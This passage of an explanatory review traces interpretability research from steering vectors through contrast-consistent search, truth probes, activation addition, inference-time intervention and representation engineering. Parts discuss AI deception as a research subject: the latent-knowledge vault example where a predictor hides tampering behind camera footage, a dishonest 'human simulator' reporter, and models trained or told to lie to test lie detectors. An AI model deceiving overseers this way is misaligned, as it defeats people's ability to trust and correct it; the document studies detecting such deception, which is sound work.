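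Each sentence needs its own optimisation, so computing the sentiment offset took 200 of them, or up to 100,000 steps in all, and rewriting a sentence takes one more. The result also covers only the editing of existing sentences, and does not show that the offset would steer a model that is writing freely. In 2023 Turner and colleagues removed most of the computation by subtracting activations recorded from ordinary prompts, which need no optimisation.

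In *Harnessing the Latent Space*, Subramani (2026) traces the idea of steering vectors to a 2019 project on LSTMs, an older kind of network that carries a running state from word to word. In that project too, a learned vector could make a frozen model reproduce a sentence, but the optimisation was very slow. The 2022 paper coined the term "steering vector" and applied it only to a vector that, when added, makes the model write a specific sentence exactly. Subramani notes that people now commonly use the term for vectors that push a model towards a concept.

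Subramani also describes the 2022 sentiment experiment as the first demonstration that concepts can be steered while a model runs. Dathathri and colleagues had already steered sentiment in a running model in 2019, so the claim is fair only for steering with a fixed vector.

### The problem of latent knowledge

Other researchers worried that a model's answers might not reflect all the information it has. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make powerful AI systems do what people intend.

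Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show if a planned sequence of actions is carried out, and the system searches for plans whose forecast looks good to people. But the forecast could also look good for a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor must take the swap or tampering into account. In this sense it "knows" about the deception, though its output doesn't reveal this.

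The obvious remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply the right answers in easy cases, and one could hope the reporter will then also answer honestly in hard cases.

Christiano and colleagues explain why this could fail. One reporter that fits the training data is the "direct translator", which puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. Another is the "human simulator", which answers with what a person would conclude from watching the video. The two give the same answers in every case that people can judge correctly, so training does not favour the translator. Where people have mislabelled examples, the simulator fits the data better. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool a person, which is when the answer matters.

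They reject a training strategy if they can describe any plausible case, however unlikely, in which it would produce the wrong reporter. Their argument shows that human labels alone can't rule out a dishonest reporter, but not that reporters trained this way would usually be dishonest.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) ran experiments on existing models and tried to find what the models know without using labels. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be. They searched a model's activations for a direction that fits this rule, a method they called contrast-consistent search (CCS).

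The method turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs both texts through the model and records the activation at the last token of each.

The two texts differ in an obvious way that has nothing to do with truth, since one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for the "No" group. Suppose the first of two numbers records the final word and the second records truth:

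| | Ends in "Yes" | Ends in "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Question whose answer is yes | (5, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Question whose answer is no | (5, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Average | (5, 0) | (0, 0) |

After the subtraction, the "Yes" column is (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the "No" column is unchanged. The values still reflect truth but no longer the final word.

This works because half the answers are yes. If every answer were yes, the "Yes" average would be (5, 1), and subtracting it would remove the signal for truth along with the signal for the word. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in all their datasets, which requires knowing the answers in advance. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reports that unbalanced datasets can stop the method from working.

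The next step is a linear probe that turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the text is true. Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. The probe's training minimises, averaged over all pairs,

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always giving 0.5, so the second term pushes one of the two toward 0.

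| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

To answer a question, the researcher averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checks whether the result is above 0.5. But the top two rows give opposite answers and have the same loss, so the loss can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues took whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, so a score can't fall below 50%. They suggest using statements joined by "and" to choose between the two readings without labels.

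They tested six models on ten datasets, including film and product reviews, topic classification and common-sense questions. They compared CCS with the models' direct (zero-shot) answers, adjusted so that each of the two labels came up half the time. They left T0 out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the adjusted zero-shot answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with the correct labels. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much as that of the zero-shot answers when the wording of the question changed.

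The average gain of four points came mostly from T5. CCS beat the zero-shot answers by 12.7 points on T5, 5.7 on GPT-J, and about two each on DeBERTa and UnifiedQA, but scored about two points lower on RoBERTa. Without T5, the average gain is under two points.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether the probe stays accurate when the model's answers get worse. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt, hoping that the models would go on giving wrong answers. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result is the closest to finding knowledge that a model's answers don't show, but it comes from a single model, and the prefix made little difference to most of the others. A prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the first prefix may have confused UnifiedQA without leading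 it to imitate errors.

They did not test models that lie on purpose, because they knew of no suitable set-up. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) later provided one by training models to make systematic errors, and probes could still recover the correct answers. However, in *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 models whose answers contradict beliefs visible in their written reasoning. Detectors that read activations did much worse on these models than on models that had been told to lie.

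### Other features with the same structure

CCS finds something that behaves like truth under negation. Its critics' main objection is that many other things do too.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried it on Meta's LLaMA 30B, using plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. Most had learned to spot the negation. At the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it, whether or not the sentences were true. The loss is close to zero because every pair resembles the first row of the table above.

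Subtracting the averages should have prevented this, and for a linear probe it very nearly does, because a straight cut can hardly separate almost all of one group from almost all of another with the same average. The probes in Levinstein and Herrmann's tables had an extra hidden layer, which allows curved boundaries, so this failure is weaker evidence against linear probes. But Levinstein and Herrmann tried many variants and found none that did better than chance.

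They also argued more generally that probes for many things other than truth pass the consistency test. For example, the probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is either false or not commonly believed, is always 1, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" passes the test as well as a probe for truth does. The same is true if any other property replaces "commonly believed".

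In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research proved a stronger result. A probe can reach the best possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether a question contains the letter z. If the probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that contain a z, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the rest, both terms of the loss are exactly 0 for every question, even though the probe's "answers" record only whether there is a z.

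The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that training would find it or that a linear probe could express it. That depends on which features stand out in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. Most of these used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, and 50 random starting points for each method.

In one experiment, they added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance (50%), and many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. A probe that simply detected "Banana" would give p⁺ = p⁻ and a high loss, because both halves of a pair end in the same word. To get a low loss, the probe has to respond to the combination of the added word and the answer before it. The model's activations evidently contain that combination in a form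 a linear probe can use.

Real data rarely looks like that, so Farquhar and colleagues tried a more natural distraction. Each prompt now included the opinion of a character, Alice, whose answers everyone supposedly copies. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The researchers acknowledge that the results could be explained equally well if the probes detected whether Alice's word and the answer were the same word.

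A third experiment avoids this problem. Alice never gives an opinion on the text being classified, but the earlier examples show that she always answers wrongly when the subject is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave wrong answers about companies and mostly right answers about everything else. PCA and clustering, the simpler methods that CCS was supposed to improve on, still gave correct answers.

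Burns and colleagues also tried dropping the CCS loss and running PCA on the differences between paired activations, which scored 70.1% against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed on individual questions more often than two unrelated methods with the same accuracies would. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs, and little from the logical properties of truth that the loss encodes. This weakens the theory behind CCS but not the case for using contrast pairs.

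Burns had anticipated part of the objection in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), arguing that if a model contains only a few truth-like features, one could list them all and work out which is the model's own view. Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) found several different probes with low loss and high accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because predicting internet text rewards a model for representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs is about as consistent as the truth. This extends the human simulator problem to many people's beliefs. The question is still open for newer methods. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many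 of eight published probes fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist.

Later papers fix some problems with CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds a clustering step to the normalisation to remove prominent distracting features as well as the effect of the final word. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) reformulated the search so that it has an exact solution. Accuracy is similar to that of CCS, but the result no longer depends on the random starting point. Neither change gives a reason to think that the feature the probe finds is the model's knowledge. Even CCS needs someone to build a dataset with clear positive and negative cases, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out.

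### A classifier for true and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell returned to using labeled data in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (April 2023). They assembled 6,084 short statements, about half of them true, on animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. The true statements include "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and the false ones include "Alan Turing invented the power loom".

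They ran the statements through language models, including OPT, a Meta model with 6.7 billion weights, and trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using the models' activations. To check that it had not just learned facts about cities, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model.

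An easier method would be to use the probability the language model assigns to the sentence. Azaria and Mitchell found that this probability is related to truth but also depends on the sentence's length and how common its words are, so their classifier was more reliable.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the classifier on LLaMA 30B and got similar results. However, classifiers that scored 81% to 83% on scientific facts scored only 37% to 41% on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A classifier that ignored the "not" would have scored about 18%, so the negation affected their output, but not enough. Training on the original facts together with negated statements about companies raised the score only to between 53% and 60%.

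Their explanation is that the classifier learned something that correlates with truth in the training sentences, such as "true and contains no negation" or "commonly believed". More varied training sentences would rule out some of these alternatives but not all, because people can only label statements whose truth they are sure of.

Even a classifier that was always right might not be reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to a person who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of what an always-wrong uncle says. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them or act on them. Calling a pattern in the activations a belief would require showing that the model uses it. Azaria and Mitchell did not intervene on the activations, so their results leave open whether the model uses the patterns they found. In October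 2023 Zou and colleagues reused the true and false statements in experiments that combined reading with control.

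## March to August 2023: activation addition and inference-time intervention

Subramani and colleagues had needed up to 500 optimisation steps to find each steering vector. In early 2023, Alex Turner and a small team found they could make one by running a network twice and subtracting one set of activations from the other. They first did this with a network that moves a mouse through a maze, and then with GPT-2.

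### The cheese vector

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network of 3.5 million weights that another group had trained. The network receives a picture of a maze containing a mouse and a piece of cheese, and outputs a probability for each possible move. In training it earned a reward whenever the mouse reached the cheese, which was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads towards the top right instead.

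To make a "cheese vector", the team ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, keeping the mouse on its starting square. They recorded the 32,768 activations at a layer about halfway through the network and subtracted the activations without the cheese from those with it. If there were only two activations, (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector would be (1, 1). They then subtracted this vector from the layer's activations at every step the mouse took.

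On the starting square, the subtraction just gives the activations for a maze without cheese. The activations are different on every other square, so a vector computed on the starting square might not have had a sensible effect elsewhere.

Mini and colleagues tested the vector in 100 mazes, at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the top right split. Subtracting it made a move towards the cheese much less likely.

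Turner then looked for a second vector. A colleague had noticed that the mouse goes to the top right more often when an open path leads all the way to the corner. So Turner ran the network on a maze with such a path and on the same maze without it, and subtracted. Adding this "top-right vector" drew the mouse to the corner. Each vector worked in only one direction:

| | Adding it | Subtracting it |
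|---|---|---|
| Cheese vector | No effect on moves towards the cheese | Fewer moves towards the cheese |
| Top-right vector | More moves towards the corner | No effect on moves towards the corner |

Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same time produced both effects. The top-right vector from one maze usually worked in others, though one from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. At 20 times its normal strength, the vector broke the mouse's behaviour. The cheese vector also worked on nearly all of the 14 sister networks, which differed in how far from the corner the cheese could be during training. The clear exception was the network trained with cheese only in the corner square, whose mouse already ignored cheese elsewhere.

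The one-way effects don't fit the idea that the strength of a concept rises and falls with the amount of its vector. Turner had no explanation for them. One possibility is that the cheese vector mostly represents the presence of cheese at a certain place. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese, while adding it would have no effect because the cheese is already in the picture. Mini and colleagues did find that subtracting the vector often amounts to stopping the network from perceiving the cheese.

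"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" describes its results as control over the network's goals. It identifies 11 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, that track where the cheese is. Setting a single activation in one of these channels to 5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching place in the maze. Replacing all 11 channels with values from another maze changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect where the mouse goes, but they could do this by recording where the cheese is, without representing how strongly the network pursues it.

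Turner proposed that the same method would work on far more than mazes, and called this the algebraic value editing conjecture. For example, one could take a language model's activations on prompts that lead to kind answers, subtract its activations on prompts that lead to unkind ones, and add the resulting "niceness vector" to later runs. Turner first put the chance that such edits would work in language models at 60%, cut it to 35% on 4 March 2023, and raised it to 65% five days later after more results.

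### Adding one prompt's activations to another

The team tested the idea on GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, 48 layers and 1,600 numbers at each position of the residual stream. They published the results in a post in May 2023 and in the paper *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) that August. By then they had dropped the name "algebraic value editing", which implied too much about what the method changes.

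Their teaching example simplifies the residual stream to one number at each position instead of 1,600. The prompt "I love dogs" has four positions, one for each word and one for the marker that GPT-2 puts in front of every text. Just before layer 6, they hold −10, 20, 35 and 5. A run on the single word " wedding" (with a leading space, like most GPT-2 tokens) has two positions, the marker and the word, which hold −10 and 36 at the same layer. Those two numbers are the wedding vector. To steer the model, one runs "I love dogs" as far as layer 6, adds the two numbers to the first two positions, and lets the run continue.

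| | Marker | I | love | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love dogs", before layer 6 | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| Wedding vector | −10 | 36 | | |
| Sum | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |

One can multiply the vector by a coefficient. With a coefficient of 2, one would add −20 and 72, giving −30 and 92 in the first two positions. The numbers at "love" and "dogs" stay the same at layer 6, but in the later layers attention carries information from the first two positions to the others, changing which word the model is likely to write next.

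The full method uses two prompts:

1. Choose a prompt with the wanted property and one with its opposite, such as "Love" and "Hate".
2. Add spaces to the shorter one until both have the same number of tokens. GPT-2 reads "Love" as one token and "Hate" as two, "H" and "ate". Without the padding, the method would subtract the activations at "ate" with nothing to set against them.
3. Run the model on both prompts and record the residual stream just before a chosen layer, at every position.
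4. Subtract the second recording from the first, position by position, and multiply by the coefficient c.
5. Run the user's prompt as far as the chosen layer, add the result at the first positions, and continue.

At each of those positions, the activation h becomes

h + c (h₊ − h₋)

where h₊ and h₋ are the activations from the two prompts. The method therefore adds a different vector at each of the first few positions, while the later methods that use a difference of means usually add one vector everywhere.

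Turner and colleagues chose the layer and the coefficient by trial and error, usually searching layers 6 to 24 and coefficients from 3 to 20. The love vector worked best at layer 6, and a more abstract vector for conspiracy theories worked best at layer 23. Adding the vector later in the prompt has a stronger effect, but adding it at the last position breaks the grammar. When they added a vector at the end of "I went up to my friend and said", for example, the most likely next words included "party" and "dress".

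### Why the vectors come in pairs

With the prompt "I hate you because", GPT-2-XL normally continues with an insult. Adding 5 times the difference between its activations for "Love" and "Hate" before layer 6 produced "you're a wonderful person". Adding the activations for "Love" alone at the same layer, with a coefficient of 10, produced rather unloving text.

A likely reason is that the activations for "Love" also include the constant offset b from the weighted sum in the first section, and whatever the model computes for any one-word text. Multiplying the activations by 10 multiplies these too. The activations for "Hate" contain most of the same things, so subtracting them leaves mostly the difference in feeling. The marker comes before both prompts, and attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so the marker's activations are the same in both runs and their difference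 is zero.

Subtracting the activations for a few spaces works better than subtracting nothing. Turner and colleagues found that spaces were the best neutral choice and the end-of-text marker was noticeably worse.

The two prompts can share most of their words. One vector was the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Adding it made the model bring up weddings more often, although "weddings" would have cancelled out if the method only added and subtracted words.

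Another experiment suggests that the vector is more than an inserted word. Turner and colleagues took the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added their difference at layer 20. The text became at most slightly angrier. Using the activations computed by layer 20 instead made it much angrier, so processing in the earlier layers contributes most of the effect.

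### What worked and what failed

Steered with the difference between its activations on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France", the model wrote that people who want to see the tower flock to the Vatican. With a vector from the phrase "Bush did 9/11 because", it wrote that Barack Obama was born in a secret CIA prison.

Turner and colleagues disclosed how they chose these examples. For each vector, they generated three completions with steering and three without, and printed the pair they found most compelling. They left out one of the 12 vectors that they thought showed a distinct ability, because its first three completions were unimpressive. They chose the example that opens the May post from 30 completions, partly to avoid profanity. Typical output is therefore probably somewhat worse than the printed samples.

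They also reported failures. In about an hour of trying, they found no vector that made the model speak French. The difference between "Je m'appelle" and "My name is" produced English text that described an "appelle" as a mare. A vector meant to make the model follow the word "goose" with a special phrase produced gibberish. They concluded that they could make the model mention a subject but not follow a conditional instruction.

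Small changes could also stop a vector from working. "Anger" minus "Calm" made text angry, but "anger" minus "calm" had little effect, although the two vectors were about equally long. On Meta's 13-billion-weight Llama-1, the Eiffel Tower and anger vectors failed, as did one meant to stop the model talking about people getting hurt.

### Measuring the effect

Turner and colleagues measured the effect most clearly by steering GPT-2-XL to talk about weddings. They gave it the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" and added the difference between its activations for "weddings" and for a blank, with a coefficient of 1. They generated 200 completions of 40 tokens for each layer where they could add this vector. A completion counted as a success if it contained at least one of nine words such as "bride", "married" or "honeymoon". The success rate was highest at layer 6, at more than 90%, compared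 with about 2% without steering.

They ran this experiment only once, without adjusting the settings. But it covers one topic and one prompt, which they had chosen because it gave the model a chance to mention weddings. Counting words also can't show whether the text made sense.

To check whether steering damaged the model, they measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. They used sentences from GPT-4 essays about the wedding industry and shipping, and divided the steered model's perplexity by the normal model's. A ratio below 1 means steering improved the predictions. For comparison, they also measured the unsteered model with the word "weddings" in front of the text.

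| | Wedding sentences | Unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the wedding vector at layer 16 | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| Putting the word "weddings" before the text | 0.890 | 1.132 |

Adding the vector and inserting the word improved predictions on wedding text by about the same amount, but only the inserted word made predictions on unrelated text worse. People don't normally steer a model by putting a stray word in front of its text, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the vector would do against a well-written prompt.

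In a larger test on 300,000 web documents, the improvement grew with the share of wedding words in a document, and predictions on documents without them stayed about the same. On 29,774 general-knowledge sentences missing their last word, such as "A salad spinner is used to remove", the model's top guesses included the correct word about as often with the wedding vector as without it.

These tests used mild settings. In the shipping test, adding the vector before layer 9 clearly worsened the model's predictions, and the 90% success rate came from adding it at layer 6. At layer 16, coefficients above 3 also began to worsen predictions. Many of the printed examples used coefficients of 4 to 15, and the team acknowledged that some of these probably made the model worse.

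An October 2024 version of the paper added tests on newer models with the love-minus-hate vector. One used prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and another used film reviews, where the aim was to continue a positive review negatively or a negative one positively. Automatic classifiers scored the results. The last two columns give disfluency, the perplexity of the generated text according to another language model, where lower is better.

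| Test | Model | Unsteered | Steered | Disfluency, unsteered | Disfluency, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Positive to negative (higher is better) | OPT | 0.175 | 0.432 | 8.95 | 24.2 |
| Negative to positive (higher is better) | OPT | 0.445 | 0.564 | 9.38 | 20.95 |
| Positive to negative (higher is better) | Llama 3 | 0.138 | 0.268 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
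| Negative to positive (higher is better) | Llama 3 | 0.417 | 0.669 | 6.09 | 15.2 |

The vector cut OPT's toxicity by about a sixth but raised disfluency by more than half. On Llama 3, toxicity fell by only about 5%. Turner and colleagues note that some loss of fluency is unavoidable in these tasks, since a kind continuation of a hateful sentence is surprising however well it is written. Still, activation addition works much better for making a model talk about a subject than for making it less toxic.

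### Inference-time intervention

In June 2023, two months before the activation addition paper, Li, Patel and colleagues at Harvard published *Inference-Time Intervention*, which describes a method for making a language model's answers more truthful. They tested it on LLaMA, a model from Meta with 7 billion weights, and on Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA that other groups had trained to follow instructions.

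"Inference-Time Intervention" used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and false answers, which gave 5,918 labeled question-and-answer pairs.

Activation addition changes the whole residual stream at one layer. Li and colleagues instead changed the output of individual attention heads. Each layer has many heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a short vector, which the layer converts to the length of the residual stream and adds to it. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all.

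Li and colleagues first chose which attention heads to use. They ran the model on each question followed by one of its answers, recorded every head's vector at the last token, and trained a separate linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. On a held-out fifth of the data, many probes did no better than guessing, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.

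The method uses probes to select heads, then steers each selected head along a direction θ. This direction runs from the head's average activation on false answers to its average activation on true ones, and it steered the model better than the probe's weights did.

The last step is to set the size of the shift. Some heads vary a lot along their direction and others very little, so Li and colleagues measured the standard deviation σ of each head's activations along θ. While the model writes, they add

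α σ θ

to the head's output at every new token, with the same strength α for all heads. They usually set α to 15 or 20. If a head's activations typically vary by 0.2 along θ, a strength of 15 moves them by 3. This is far outside the head's normal range, but each head supplies only a small part of what the layer adds to the stream.

Because the shift is the same for every input, one can also store it in the model's weights, so that steering requires no extra computation.

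### How much more truthful the answers became

On TruthfulQA, a model can get a perfect score for truthfulness by answering "I have no comment" to every question, so the main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. The benchmark's developers trained two versions of GPT-3 to judge the answers.

On Alpaca, this combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, and on Vicuna from 51.5% to 74.0%. Li and colleagues found the directions on one half of the questions and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. In the abstract, they describe the Alpaca figures as truthfulness, but the figures are the combined score. Alpaca's share of true answers alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%.

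Vicuna shows the trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. Its share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but dividing the combined score by the share of true answers suggests that informative answers fell from about 93% to about 84%. When Li and colleagues increased the intervention strength on LLaMA, the model answered "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score rose and then fell. They recommend that users choose the strength according to how much they mind false answers compared with unhelpful ones.

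On plain LLaMA, they compared several directions:

| Direction | Combined score |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% |
| Probe weights | 34.8% |
| Difference of means | 42.3% |

The direction from Burns and colleagues' contrast-consistent search did only slightly better than a random one. Shifting only the selected heads gave 42.3%, compared with 35.4% for shifting every head.

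Inference-time intervention scored 43.5% when it used only 5% of the questions to find the directions. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5% with the same amount of data. Combining the two scored 51.4%, so the method was useful alongside good prompting but did not replace it.

The gains were much smaller on the multiple-choice form of the test, where the model gets a point if it gives the true answer a higher probability than any of the false ones. Alpaca's score rose from 27.8% to 31.9% and Vicuna's from 33.3% to 38.9%.

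Li and colleagues also applied the LLaMA directions, without adjustment, to three other question sets. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions people typed into Google, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects. These gains make it less likely that the directions capture only the style of TruthfulQA's answers.

Li and colleagues took the results as a sign that language models may represent how likely something is to be true even when they write falsehoods. Their evidence includes a gap of about 40 percentage points between how often a probe could tell true answers from false ones and how often LLaMA's own answers were correct. Part of this gap arises because the probe would be right half the time by guessing, whereas LLaMA had to write its own answers. The steering result is stronger evidence because Li and colleagues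 changed the activations, which Azaria and Mitchell had not done, and got more true answers. But Levinstein and Herrmann's objection still applies, since the direction could represent something that usually goes along with truth, such as "what a careful reference book would say".

### Comparing the two methods

| | Activation addition | Inference-time intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One pair of prompts, no labels | As few as 40 labelled examples, usually a few hundred |
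| Place | The residual stream before one layer | The output of 48 selected attention heads |
| Tokens | The first few positions of the prompt | Every token the model writes |
| Aim | Any topic, feeling or style that a pair of prompts can express | Truthful answers |

Activation addition is quick to try because it needs only one pair of prompts, and Turner and colleagues found most of their vectors within minutes. But the difference between two prompts also includes differences unrelated to the intended concept, which may be why lower-case letters were enough to spoil the anger vector. Averaging over many labelled answers cancels much of this, as averaging word pairs had done for Mikolov, Chen and colleagues in 2013, but someone has to collect and label the answers for each new concept.

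Side effects are harder to compare, because the groups measured them on different models and at different strengths. On ordinary web text, inference-time intervention raised Vicuna's average prediction error (cross-entropy) from 2.63 to 3.36, roughly doubling its perplexity. The wedding vector at layer 16 left perplexity on unrelated text almost unchanged, but it was added with a coefficient of only 1 and only at the start of each text.

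Both methods need access to the model's internal activations. Companies that sell access to models over the internet usually don't provide this, so in practice outsiders could use the methods only on models with public weights.

### "Activation engineering"

The May 2023 post introduced the term "activation engineering" for techniques that steer a model by modifying its activations. The team presented it as a third option beside prompt engineering, which changes the input, and fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Besides adding vectors, the term covers switching off an attention head and setting a single activation in the maze network, but not reading a concept from the activations without changing them. Turner and colleagues also applied the term to earlier work, including that of Dathathri and of Subramani. Its overlap with "representation engineering", the name that Zou and colleagues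 introduced in October 2023, later led to a dispute over names and priority.

Subramani and colleagues had already added vectors to a language model's activations, but activation addition made such vectors easy to create. Anyone with a computer able to run the model could write two short prompts, run the model on each and see the result at once.

Activation addition also gave better evidence of how the model represents concepts than optimised steering vectors did. Optimisation could find a vector that produces the target text by pushing the network in a way unrelated to how it normally represents anything. Activation addition instead uses the difference between activations from two ordinary runs. If adding that difference makes the text more loving, the model must already represent something about love in a form that survives subtraction and addition. Turner and colleagues treated this as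 evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, since it shows that the model uses the direction and not just that a probe can find it. They still selected among prompts, layers and coefficients, but this left far less room for selection than using gradient descent to adjust each of a vector's hundreds of numbers.

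## October 2023: the representation engineering paper, its methods and results

By the autumn of 2023, several groups had read concepts from a model's activations or used them to steer the model, but each had its own method and usually a single aim, such as truthful answers. In October, Zou and colleagues combined the two kinds of work under one name, representation engineering. The 21 co-authors came from nine institutions. The lead author, Andy Zou, was at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the last author, Dan Hendrycks, was the Center's director.

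"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" described its subject as an "emerging area" and credited Burns, Li, Turner and others with earlier steps. It added the name, a standard procedure for finding directions, two stronger ways of controlling a model, and experiments on nine safety-related topics, from lying to reciting memorised text. It also took an argument from neuroscience for studying whole representations instead of neurons and circuits.

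### Linear Artificial Tomography

The procedure is called Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), after brain scanning. The researcher gives a model a series of texts and records its activations, much as a neuroscientist shows volunteers a series of stimuli and records how their brains respond.

The first step is to design the stimulus and the task. Zou and colleagues distinguish concepts, which a text can contain to varying degrees (truthfulness, risk), from functions, which are things a model does (lying, seeking power). To find a concept such as truthfulness, they put a question and an answer into a template that asks the model to consider how truthful the answer is and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". Because the model is about to name an amount, its activation at that point should contain its estimate. When they gave the model descriptions of pleasant and unpleasant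 events without a template asking about happiness, the directions they found were much less accurate.

To find how a model represents a function such as honesty, they run it on the same text under two instructions. The model gets a true statement from Azaria and Mitchell's collection, once after being told to pretend to be an honest person and once after being told to pretend to be a dishonest one. The statement is identical in both runs, so any difference between the activations at its words must come from the instruction.

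The second step is to record the activations. For a concept, the researcher usually keeps only those at the last token of the template. For a function such as honesty, they keep those at every token of the reply, on the assumption that the model is being honest or dishonest at each one. A 20-token statement therefore gives 20 pairs of activations.

The third step is to fit a linear model, which gives the direction. Any method from the first section would work, including a probe or a difference of means. Zou and colleagues mostly subtracted activations in pairs, scaled each difference to length 1, and ran principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences. They call the first principal component the reading vector. Its dot product with a new activation is the score.

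### Why the signs alternate

PCA begins by subtracting the average, which would remove the difference between dishonest and honest that all the pairs share. Bolukbasi and colleagues had faced the same problem with their gendered word pairs.

Zou and colleagues avoid this by multiplying every second difference by −1. Suppose four pairs all differ by 4 along the first number, which records honesty, and by 1 in either direction along the second, which records something irrelevant:

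| Pair | Honest minus dishonest | The same, after subtracting the average | With alternating signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (−4, −1) |
| 2 | (4, −1) | (0, −1) | (4, −1) |
| 3 | (4, −1) | (0, −1) | (−4, 1) |
| 4 | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, 1) |

In the third column, all the variation is along the irrelevant number, so PCA would return (0, 1). The last column already averages (0, 0), so subtracting the average changes nothing. Its variance is 16 along the honesty axis and 1 along the irrelevant one, so PCA returns (1, 0).

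In general, if the differences have average μ and covariance matrix Σ, PCA on the plain differences finds the top axis of Σ, while PCA on the alternating ones finds the top axis of

Σ + μμᵀ

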